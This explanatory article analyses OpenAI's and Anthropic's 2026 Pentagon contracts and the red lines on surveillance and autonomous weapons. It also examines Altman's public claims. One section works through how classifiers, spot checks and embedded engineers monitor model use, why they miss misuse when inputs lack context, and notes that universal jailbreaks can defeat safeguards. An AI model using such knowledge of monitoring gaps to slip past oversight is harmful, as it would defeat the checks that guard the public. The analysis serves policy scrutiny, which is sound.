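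Bullock was puzzled that the Pentagon would accept this language just after trying to ruin Anthropic for requesting something very similar. Tillipman argues that OpenAI's structure removed the danger of a supplier switching off its model mid-operation, and looked like an agreement rather than a constraint. The Pentagon may also have cared more about which company was asking than about the wording.

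### Could Hegseth change the weapons policy by himself?

The 2 March amendment did not mention weapons, so the original clause still depends on whether "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. Amodei told staff that the relevant policy was no real protection, because the Biden administration had set it and Hegseth could change it alone.

He was right about Hegseth's power but imprecise about the policy, Directive 3000.09, which predates the Biden administration. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version on 21 November 2012, according to Breaking Defense. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Biden administration issued the current version on 25 January 2023, and one official called the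 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop in the ordinary sense, with a person approving each attack. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term with no fixed level that suits every case. A commander who carefully decides when and where to release a weapon might satisfy the directive even if the weapon then picks its own targets. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that the directive does not prohibit autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

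This makes Anthropic's position stronger than the memo did. Despite what the memo seemed to concede, the existing policy would not have satisfied the second exception as Amodei had publicly described it, because the Pentagon could comply with the directive and still field a fully autonomous weapon.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 to speed up the adoption of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego's office said the Pentagon had 90 days to revise it and was told to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

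The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to be public. The order came from Trump, not Hegseth, but Amodei had worried about changes that didn't need a vote in Congress, and neither man needed one.

Just Security also argues that an internal policy of this kind matters because some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and the military fields them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The military could remove the human operator from those weapons by revising a document, without changing the hardware.

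Congress could pass laws that Hegseth could not change on his own. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Senate panel has approved more detailed rules for autonomous weapons, which would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

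### Did OpenAI's contract fix the rules of February 2026?

OpenAI's blog post addressed Amodei's worry, stating that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon would still have to meet today's standards even if it later relaxed the rules. When someone on X asked which words did this, Mulligan pointed to the published clauses. Asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, she replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing.

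The published wording does not express that intention very well. The sentence about testing cites the directive of 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. If Hegseth withdrew the directive, the Pentagon could say that its policy no longer required human control of some weapon, and the restriction would no longer apply to that weapon. The Pentagon might be able to say this even with the directive in place, because the restriction depends on a rule that requires "human control" and the directive refers only to "human judgment".

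Howard and Versweyveld argue that even the sentence that includes a date doesn't lock in that version of the directive, because it only describes what the directive requires. That seems too strict, since the sentence says AI in these weapons "must undergo" testing, and OpenAI could reasonably argue in court that the parties included the date for a reason. Mowshowitz also sees a case that the dated version is locked in, but thinks the directive is not much of a barrier in practice.

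Howard and Versweyveld's most useful precedent for the undated words is *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. During the savings and loan crisis, regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy banks that took over failing ones. Congress then abolished the treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld say the court held that this meant the statutes in force at any given time, including later ones. Lawyers who want a contract to follow the law as it stood at signing normally add a "freezing clause", and the published extracts of OpenAI's contract do not contain one.

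Howard and Versweyveld also cite older Supreme Court cases holding that private contracts cannot stop Congress or a state from passing new laws. Those cases are less relevant because OpenAI was not trying to stop anyone from legislating. A supplier and a customer can agree on limits narrower than the law, and a later law permitting more would not undo the customer's promise. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) calls the idea that a contractor can never restrict government use a "fundamental misunderstanding" of procurement law. OpenAI could therefore have asked for a promise that stayed the same whatever happened to the directive, but the clauses it chose to publish do not appear to include one.

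### The best case for OpenAI

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It cited a third red line, which Anthropic did not have, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract clause behind that red line is narrower, covering only decisions that existing rules already reserve for a human. It would not stop a Pentagon office from scoring people automatically if no rule required a person to approve the scores.

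OpenAI's argument about deployment is better, because it relies on a physical obstacle rather than on how the Pentagon interprets a word. OpenAI agreed to provide its models only through the cloud, on computers where it runs its own safeguards, and not on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. A drone that must choose targets after the enemy has jammed its radio needs a model on board, and OpenAI would not supply one.

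The cloud restriction does not cover every kind of autonomous weapon. A model in a data centre could select targets and send them to weapons over a network without anyone checking them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because its models would have run in the cloud anyway.

OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but Tillipman doubts this would help much. Under ordinary procurement rules, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an other transaction agreement, a more flexible deal in which the two sides negotiate their own rules for disputes. If OpenAI has the same kind of agreement, it may have better rights, but it has not published them. Either way, it could withdraw its model only after the misuse had happened. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post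 report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to pull it out before a replacement was ready.

In a longer academic paper on the dispute, Tillipman (2026) makes perhaps the strongest point in OpenAI's favour, that the company's control over its cloud deployment and safeguards might in practice constrain the Pentagon more than the express restrictions Anthropic had sought. A model can block a request immediately, whereas a contract only gives the supplier grounds for complaint. This advantage depends on how well the safeguards work and whether OpenAI may block a use that the contract treats as lawful. OpenAI said it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards but did not publish the clause granting that discretion. In his January strategy, Hegseth had told the department to use models free from such constraints.

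### What has come out since

The deal was still unfinished when the memo leaked. Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the 2 March wording but had not yet formally signed it. According to The Decoder, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said on 4 March that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated" and that OpenAI and the Pentagon had three months to settle open questions.

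More of the contract became public in September 2026, after a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. They include a version of OpenAI's contract dated 27 February, which confirms that OpenAI engineers will work inside the military, possibly at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. A section called "System Oversight" might show how much control OpenAI has, but the government blacked out all of it.

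Another document in the release asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it turns down as few military requests as possible. This would be damaging to OpenAI if the document were final. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on 6 February indicating that they had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number as this document. OpenAI says the document was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not include it.

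A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that. The request was only for final contracts, and nobody had marked the document as a draft. The document is at least good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, whatever OpenAI finally signed.

OpenAI has not announced any change to its terms since 2 March. In September, its spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines. The spokesperson described them as "no use" for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, without the conditions in the published clauses. If a later version of the contract also omits those conditions, OpenAI's terms on weapons are now much closer to what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI has not released the wording.

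The public knows even less about the Pentagon's other suppliers. By 1 May the Pentagon had signed contracts for classified work with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026). The announcement did not include the terms. Hegseth's strategy called for "any lawful use" language in every such contract by early July, so most of these companies probably accepted it. The documents released for Google and xAI have no section on system oversight, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so the missing section is weak evidence of what those contracts contain.

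Civilian agencies may soon make the same demand. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration has drafted a clause that would require suppliers to allow any lawful government purpose. The clause would also prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", which include Anthropic's two exceptions.

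## Were OpenAI's technical safeguards mostly "safety theater"?

Some of OpenAI's safeguards probably were theater, at least as protection for the two exceptions. Amodei was right that a program cannot enforce a rule about facts outside a user's request if it receives only that request. But OpenAI also planned to keep its model in the cloud, behind safeguards it ran itself, and to send cleared staff to work with the Pentagon. Those measures can supply some of the missing facts. Outsiders cannot check how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI does not appear to have published test results for its classified system and the government blacked out the contract's section on testing and refining the models.

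### What OpenAI said it would build

OpenAI calls its technical safeguards a safety stack. The stack is meant to put several barriers around a model so that one may catch what another misses.

One barrier to misuse is the model's training, and OpenAI said it would not give the Pentagon a "guardrails off" version. Trained refusals stop misuse when the request is obviously harmful. Biddle found, for example, that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank enemy fighters for drone strikes. A military model would presumably have to answer some questions like that, so the consumer version's refusals are a poor guide to what the Pentagon's version would refuse.

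OpenAI also said it would run and update classifiers. A classifier can block a request, or flag it for someone to review later even if the main model has already answered it. If OpenAI discovered a new kind of misuse, it could retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

Because the model stays in the cloud, OpenAI can keep its classifiers between the user and the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) noted that cloud systems are also easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

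OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and that cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". These staff could learn things that the requests themselves don't contain, such as why an office wants a particular analysis. OpenAI said they would help the government and improve the system, and did not mention any role in approving strikes. They are separate from the human in the loop who decides whether to use force.

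OpenAI claimed this arrangement would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. Amodei's argument is strongest against that claim.

### The missing context

Both exceptions depend on circumstances. Suppose an officer asks a model to rank forty vehicles by how likely each is to be carrying weapons. If a person studies the ranking before anyone fires, this is ordinary military analysis. If software passes the top vehicle straight to a missile, the model becomes part of a fully autonomous weapon. The model receives the same forty descriptions in both cases, and the difference arises only after it answers.

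The same problem affects surveillance. A table of names and purchases may look identical whether the customers agreed to share it or a broker sold it without their knowledge. A model or classifier that receives identical inputs must either allow both uses or block both. Better training does not help, because the input does not show whether the customers consented. The user could say that they did, but the model usually cannot verify this.

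Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his own opinions, made nearly the same argument the day before the memo leaked. Barak (2026), *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service. Even a well-behaved agent, he wrote, might not be able to tell that its superiors had chosen someone for an audit for political reasons. Unlike a human auditor, who goes home and reads the news, a model may have no information beyond the task.

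Amodei's argument is weaker on nationality than on consent or human review. Location data usually includes coordinates, and phones that spend every night in Chicago mostly belong to Americans. OpenAI could train a classifier to flag files of such data. The classifier would do worse with Americans travelling abroad, or with records that someone had reduced to numbered accounts.

### An illustration with invented numbers

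Suppose the Pentagon sends OpenAI's model 10,000 requests to analyse files of personal records. The contract permits the 9,900 requests about foreigners abroad but forbids the other 100, which are about Americans. Nothing in the model's input distinguishes the two groups. Before any screening, the odds that a given request is forbidden are 1 to 99.

A classifier now flags 20% of the requests. Since it cannot distinguish the two groups, it flags about 20% of each, or 20 forbidden requests and 1,980 permitted ones. Only 1% of the flagged requests are forbidden, the same share as among all requests. OpenAI could make the classifier stricter, but it would block far more legitimate work and be no better at telling the two groups apart.

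This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating odds on new evidence:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of forbidden requests flagged ÷ share of permitted requests flagged)

When the inputs are identical, the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

Now suppose OpenAI's staff can also see purchasing records that show where each file came from. The records correctly flag 90 of the 100 forbidden requests but also flag 198 (2%) of the permitted ones. The fraction is now 0.90 ÷ 0.02, or 45, and the odds rise to 45 to 99.

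| Screening method | Forbidden requests flagged (of 100) | Permitted requests flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that flags 20% | 20 | 1,980 | 1% |
| Classifier that flags 90% | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |
| Purchasing records | 90 | 198 | 31% |

An auditor with those records would have 288 requests to investigate instead of 10,000, and nearly a third of them would be real violations.

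Spot checks can help too. If engineers examine a random 1% of requests, and know enough about each to recognise a violation, they have a 1% chance of catching any particular one. With 100 violations they have about a 63% chance of catching at least one, and with 500 the chance is over 99%. Barak argues similarly that because mass surveillance is "mass", the safety stack "does not need to be perfect to prevent it". This works if the surveillance takes many requests. But one request could cover a file on a million people, and the engineers would have a 1% chance of seeing it.

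Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives an example of context improving a classifier. The company's classifier for dangerous nuclear questions flagged some conversations that were only about current events, and the mistake became clear when another tool reviewed several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know the company had switched it on. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about surveillance, because a question about building a bomb usually looks dangerous from its wording, while a request to sort phone records often doesn't.

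Refusals and classifiers can fail even when the danger is visible in the text. According to Lawfare, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5, it conceded that it was probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards broadly. British government testers had found none in more than 1,000 hours, so the safeguards were useful. Anthropic still added another control, a 30-day retention policy for the data users sent to the model.

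Amodei's "20% real" is an informal estimate that puts a single number on safeguards that vary widely. In the illustration, the classifier adds nothing, while the purchasing records make a flag about 31 times as likely to be correct. OpenAI's real figure would depend on how much its staff can find out about the Pentagon's work.

### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI said its cloud deployment "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". A drone cut off by jamming would require edge deployment, but a weapon that receives its targets over a network from a model in a data centre would not. Such a weapon would need a working connection, but a commander might accept that for a stationary target such as a building.

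*Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) cites a source who told The Verge that large algorithms in the cloud already carry out much of the "kill chain", the steps from identifying a target to attacking it. The source added that mass surveillance needs so much data that it is practically impossible outside the cloud. Keeping OpenAI's model off edge devices therefore does not prevent surveillance, although running it in the cloud might help OpenAI notice it.

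Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that by March, Claude was proposing targets in the war with Iran through Palantir's Maven system. Barak thinks OpenAI's models may eventually help people select targets too, and wants very extensive testing before that happens. Neither use is a fully autonomous weapon as long as someone properly examines each proposal. But if the military later dropped that review, the model could still run in the same data centre and receive the same requests.

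Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had already joined a team competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. OpenAI's models would translate spoken commands into digital instructions, which the company said was consistent with its usage policy. A language model used this way can contribute to an autonomous weapon without choosing its targets, steering it or firing it.

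Barak doubts that anyone would have run a killer drone from a large cloud model, because a general-purpose model is a very poor fit for the job. If he is right, the Pentagon gave up little by agreeing to the restriction.

### What could OpenAI's cleared staff see and stop?

Amodei complained in the memo that embedded engineers can look at only a small fraction of queries. Mowshowitz points out that they can also look at queries flagged by a classifier. That would be far more efficient than random checks, but only if the flags are informative, and they may not be informative about the facts that worried Amodei.

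Engineers could learn more by talking to the analysts they work with, who might mention that a file came from a data broker or that nobody reviews a certain list before it goes to a weapons crew. But a security clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets. The Pentagon would still decide which operations OpenAI's staff could know about, and Mowshowitz notes that it could also delay their clearances. Barak accepts that secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect and says the public might never have heard about the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked its files.

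OpenAI does seem to have won a concession that Anthropic could not. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its contract lets it send engineers whenever it wants, and the memo confirmed that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic similar terms.

It is less clear what the engineers could do about a violation. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees in early March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise, but it did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. An engineer who noticed a forbidden search could presumably tell OpenAI's managers, who could tighten the safeguards or threaten to end the contract, but the search might be over by then.

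OpenAI's software could act sooner, but Tillipman asks which contract term would prevail if the software blocked a lawful request. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI wrote on LinkedIn that the Pentagon's position was "refuse whatever requests you want", as long as OpenAI did not use its policies to govern military operations. Glover reports that Mulligan also considers technical controls often more reliable than contract clauses.

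The two sides in Anthropic's negotiations apparently saw it differently. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* reports a belief that a clause allowing all legal uses would make it illegal to design safeguards that deliberately refuse legal and otherwise safe requests. Mowshowitz does not vouch for this theory, but if it is correct, Anthropic needed the two exceptions in its contract before it could enforce them with software. It would also mean that OpenAI's safeguards against surveillance became much more secure on 2 March, when the amendment gave a contractual basis to them but not to its safeguards against autonomous weapons.

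Altman sounded less confident than Mulligan. He hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would want to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

### Had other labs dropped their safeguards?

OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of other AI labs, which it said had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. It did not name the labs in that sentence, but Claude was the only model then running on the military's classified networks, and the same post claimed that OpenAI's deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

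The charge that Anthropic had removed its guardrails looks wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says these models went through the same safety testing as Anthropic's other models. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Gov also had trained refusals, classifiers that could block or flag requests, and engineers who could monitor queries. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee who publicly said the deal wasn't worth it, had thought Anthropic was supplying a model without guardrails. According to Mowshowitz, this prompted Sam McAllister of Anthropic to describe Claude Gov's extra safeguards publicly.

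OpenAI had a stronger case about usage policies. The federal court in California later treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. This is hard to reconcile with engineers being able to monitor queries. Perhaps Claude Gov's safeguards were aimed at other dangers, and the engineers saw only what the Pentagon let them see. Anthropic also had a reason to stress its lack of control in court, because the government had designated it a supply chain risk under a law about sabotage.

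If the court's account is right, Anthropic did depend on its contract to protect the two exceptions. It may have done so because, according to the memo, it had worked with refusals, classifiers and embedded engineers and concluded that they could not enforce these particular rules. OpenAI had not yet put a model on a classified network, so it had less experience with which to dispute that conclusion.

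OpenAI's criticism also applies to its own earlier conduct. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had agreed to loosen its safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

### What did OpenAI deliver?

When the memo leaked, OpenAI and the Pentagon had not settled the technical safety mechanisms or the specific ways the Pentagon would use the model, according to The Decoder. Amodei could therefore judge only the general approach. Barak also thought it was too soon to declare victory, and wanted OpenAI to begin with the least risky and most familiar uses.

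OpenAI's safeguards can keep its own technology out of a surveillance programme, but they cannot stop the programme. By 1 May, OpenAI was one of eight companies with agreements to deploy on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon said the first seven would help to "augment warfighter decision-making", Reuters reported in a story carried by the Miami Herald. The eight include Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, so if OpenAI's model refuses a request, an analyst may be able to try a competitor's.

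The Pentagon also approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Security testing normally checks whether outsiders could break into a system or steal its data, not whether the Pentagon itself could misuse the model.

In the contract documents released in September, the disputed version used the phrase "minimal refusal rates" to define "OpenAI Mission Models", which OpenAI was supposed to test and refine for national security problems. Biddle reports that the classified contract of 27 February also has a section headed "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out all of its text. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI, but that does not show how often the classified system refuses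 requests.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That may be too pessimistic. A military model has to discuss weapons and killing in ways that a consumer model won't, but it could still refuse to track Americans. Khlaaf also objected to private companies deciding what guardrails should constrain a state's use of AI in war. That objection applies equally to Anthropic's red lines and OpenAI's safety stack.

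## Did Altman tell "straight up lies"?

Altman probably did not tell "straight up lies." He made OpenAI's limits sound much closer to Anthropic's than they were, and one of his claims, about surveillance, was arguably false. But there is little evidence that he knew it was false, and he spoke up for Anthropic with the Pentagon while negotiating his own deal.

### Which statements did Amodei mean?

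No published excerpt shows which of Altman's sentences Amodei called lies. TechCrunch, as excerpted by Slashdot, reported "straight up lies" as describing OpenAI's messaging about the deal. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reported it as describing many of Altman's comments, and quoted Amodei calling the messaging "an example of who they really are". The only clear target of the accusation is Altman "presenting himself as a peacemaker and dealmaker".

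Altman was still settling the last details by phone with Emil Michael at 10 p.m. on Friday 27 February, according to Frenkel, Metz and Barnes in *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*. Amodei wrote within a few hours of the announcement, so he was reacting to what Altman had told OpenAI staff on Thursday evening, told CNBC on Friday morning and posted on X late on Friday. OpenAI's long blog post and Altman's question session on X both came on Saturday, so Amodei almost certainly didn't have them in mind.

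| First said in public | Claim | False? | Misleading? | Evidence of intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–27 February | OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines | Not as a list of uses | Yes | Weak |
| 27 February | The Pentagon agrees with OpenAI's principles, and they are in the contract | Arguably, on surveillance | Yes | Weak |
| 27 February | OpenAI asked for the same terms for every lab | No | A little | None |
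| 28 February | The deal has more guardrails than Anthropic's | Nobody outside can check | Yes | Weak |
| 28 February | OpenAI opposes the supply chain risk designation | No | No | None |

### The shared red lines

On Thursday evening Altman told his staff that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and wanted people to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. He called these OpenAI's main red lines. The next morning, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), he told CNBC that there were a few red lines "we share with Anthropic" and that he thought Anthropic's people "really do care about safety".

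This was true as a list of forbidden uses, but the companies differed over whether to forbid those uses when the law allowed them, as Anthropic wanted. In a staff memo obtained by Axios for *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, Altman wrote that OpenAI would ask for a contract covering every use that was neither illegal nor "unsuited to cloud deployments". He gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples of what the contract would leave out. In other words, he expected the surveillance to be excluded as unlawful and the weapons as unsuited to the cloud. Amodei had complained publicly that same day that the law permitted too much surveillance, so a careful reader of both texts could have spotted the disagreement, though someone watching CNBC would have had very little chance of doing so.

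The best evidence that Altman meant to mislead is that, when he told CNBC on Friday morning that the two companies shared red lines, he had probably already agreed in outline to the condition Anthropic was refusing. Frenkel and colleagues report that he and Michael spoke on Wednesday and within a day drafted a rough framework in which OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard.

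The case that Altman lied isn't very strong, because he was fairly open about what he was doing. His memo to staff said that he was seeking a classified deal and gave the rough terms, and the Wall Street Journal reported on it before Axios did. Mowshowitz, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, also thought that Altman did not seem to understand how the two sets of red lines differed. If that is right, Altman was wrong about an important matter in his own negotiation, but he wasn't lying about it.

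### What had the Pentagon agreed to?

In Friday night's post on X, Altman named two of OpenAI's most important safety principles: "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force". He wrote that the Pentagon agreed with them and that OpenAI had put them in the agreement.

Altman's statement about force was accurate if read carefully, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Bloomberg pointed out the next day that his wording stopped short of Anthropic's red line and closely followed existing Pentagon policy.

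Altman's account of the deal was less accurate on surveillance. The clauses OpenAI published on Saturday mostly restated existing law and did not explicitly prohibit mass domestic surveillance. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official who defended the deal on X, described it more modestly than Altman had. He wrote that the Pentagon's contract "references certain existing legal authorities" and includes some agreed safety mechanisms, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

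The Pentagon also probably didn't agree with the principle as most readers would understand it. On Friday afternoon, about six hours before he settled OpenAI's deal, Michael was on a call with Anthropic's executives. People briefed on the talks told Frenkel and colleagues that he wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans. Anthropic considered this mass surveillance. Michael could tell Altman in good conscience that the Pentagon opposed mass surveillance, because the Pentagon considered this kind of analysis lawful and didn't call it mass surveillance.

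No public evidence shows that Altman knew what Michael was asking Anthropic for, and OpenAI has said the Pentagon never asked it for such analysis. He seems to have accepted an assurance without finding out what it covered, which was careless when he was publicly announcing a prohibition. OpenAI then published the relevant clauses within a day, and outside lawyers found the gap almost immediately. If OpenAI had known that Altman had lied about the contract, it would have had good reason to withhold those clauses.

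### OpenAI's claims after the memo

Several of OpenAI's least defensible statements came on Saturday 28 February or later, so they can't be what Amodei was angry about on Friday.

OpenAI's blog post claimed "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's", qualified with "we think" and, further down, "based on what we know". Outsiders can't properly compare the two arrangements without seeing both contracts in full, but one supporting argument looks wrong. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan said during Saturday's question session that Anthropic's classified deployments involved "reduced or removed safety guardrails". Claude Gov did have guardrails, but Mulligan's colleague Aidan McLaughlin had also believed Mulligan's claim, so it was probably a mistake circulating at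 OpenAI and not a smear she invented.

OpenAI also wrote that its contract made "explicit" that lawful use did not include mass domestic surveillance, but none of the clauses it published does this. Mulligan came close to admitting the problem when she said that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". In the same sentence she called the prohibition on mass domestic surveillance a binding condition of use. If both claims were true, the prohibition didn't cover the practice that worried Amodei most. The amendment of 2 March, which explicitly mentions purchased data, brought the contract much closer to OpenAI's description of it.

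OpenAI also wrote in the blog post, "We don't know why Anthropic could not reach this deal". It may have meant that it did not know what had happened in the private talks, but the statement is still hard to accept as written, because OpenAI answered Anthropic's reasons one by one further down the page.

On Tuesday 3 March, Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the operation in Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. This position is compatible with having red lines, since Anthropic also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But Altman's tone was much closer to Hegseth's than to the solidarity he had expressed on CNBC four days earlier.

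### Was Altman a peacemaker?

Amodei thought Altman was pretending to be a peacemaker while helping the administration "by undercutting our public support", as quoted by The Decoder.

OpenAI had been discussing classified work with the Pentagon since at least mid-February, and Axios reported that those talks sped up as the fight with Anthropic got worse. Michael and Altman spoke by phone on Wednesday 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, and Michael says he made the call. "I needed to hurry and find alternatives," he told The New Yorker, as relayed by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump." Altman asked what he could do for the country.

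Altman used his access partly on Anthropic's behalf. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) reports that he told the Pentagon not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk because doing so would chill its relations with the technology industry. OpenAI says it also asked the government to try to resolve things with Anthropic. On Saturday, after agreeing his own contract, Altman publicly called the designation "a very bad decision from the DOW" and said he hoped the department would reverse it. On 4 March, OpenAI's Connie LaRossa told a conference that the company was "actually working to have" the designation removed, and that the government shouldn't apply it to an American company with such an important tool.

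Altman's opposition seems sincere, because he had a self-interested reason for it. If the Pentagon could blacklist one American AI company over the terms of a contract, it could do the same to OpenAI.

Altman's request that the Pentagon offer the same terms to every lab helped Anthropic much less. The terms included "all lawful purposes", which Amodei had publicly turned down. Altman also wrote that in OpenAI's opinion "everyone should be willing to accept" them, which implied that Anthropic was being difficult. Lewin said so openly, calling OpenAI's terms the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". A week later, Michael said he wanted to give all the labs "the same exact terms", according to Fortune (2026), so Altman largely got what he asked for, but this did nothing to end Anthropic's dispute.

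OpenAI's talks also hurt Anthropic's bargaining position. People on both sides told Frenkel and colleagues that by Friday afternoon, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over only a few words about surveillance. Michael demanded to speak to Amodei, who was in a meeting and needed more time. Michael already had a framework with OpenAI, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic no extension. Without OpenAI, his main alternative would have been xAI's Grok, which Axios reported was not seen as a full replacement for Claude. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, who blamed the AI companies collectively for having "let the administration play them off against one another as market competitors".

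This may not have changed the outcome. Trump told Hegseth on Friday morning that he had already prepared a post ordering agencies to drop Anthropic, and he published it while the two sides were still talking. OpenAI also lacked the security accreditation for classified systems, so it could not simply take over Claude's work that weekend.

Amodei therefore had a point about how Altman's deal affected the negotiations, but he had much less evidence about its purpose. Altman's Slack messages to staff, which Axios obtained in late March, suggest that he had two aims. He wrote that it might be a good time to work out a classified deal with Michael. He also wrote that it was strange to be working so hard to "save" a rival whose chief executive he believed had spent years trying to destroy OpenAI. Many of the employees he was writing to sympathised with Anthropic, so he had a reason to emphasise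 his efforts to help it. But he wrote some of these messages before anyone knew how the week would end, and they match what he was telling the Pentagon.

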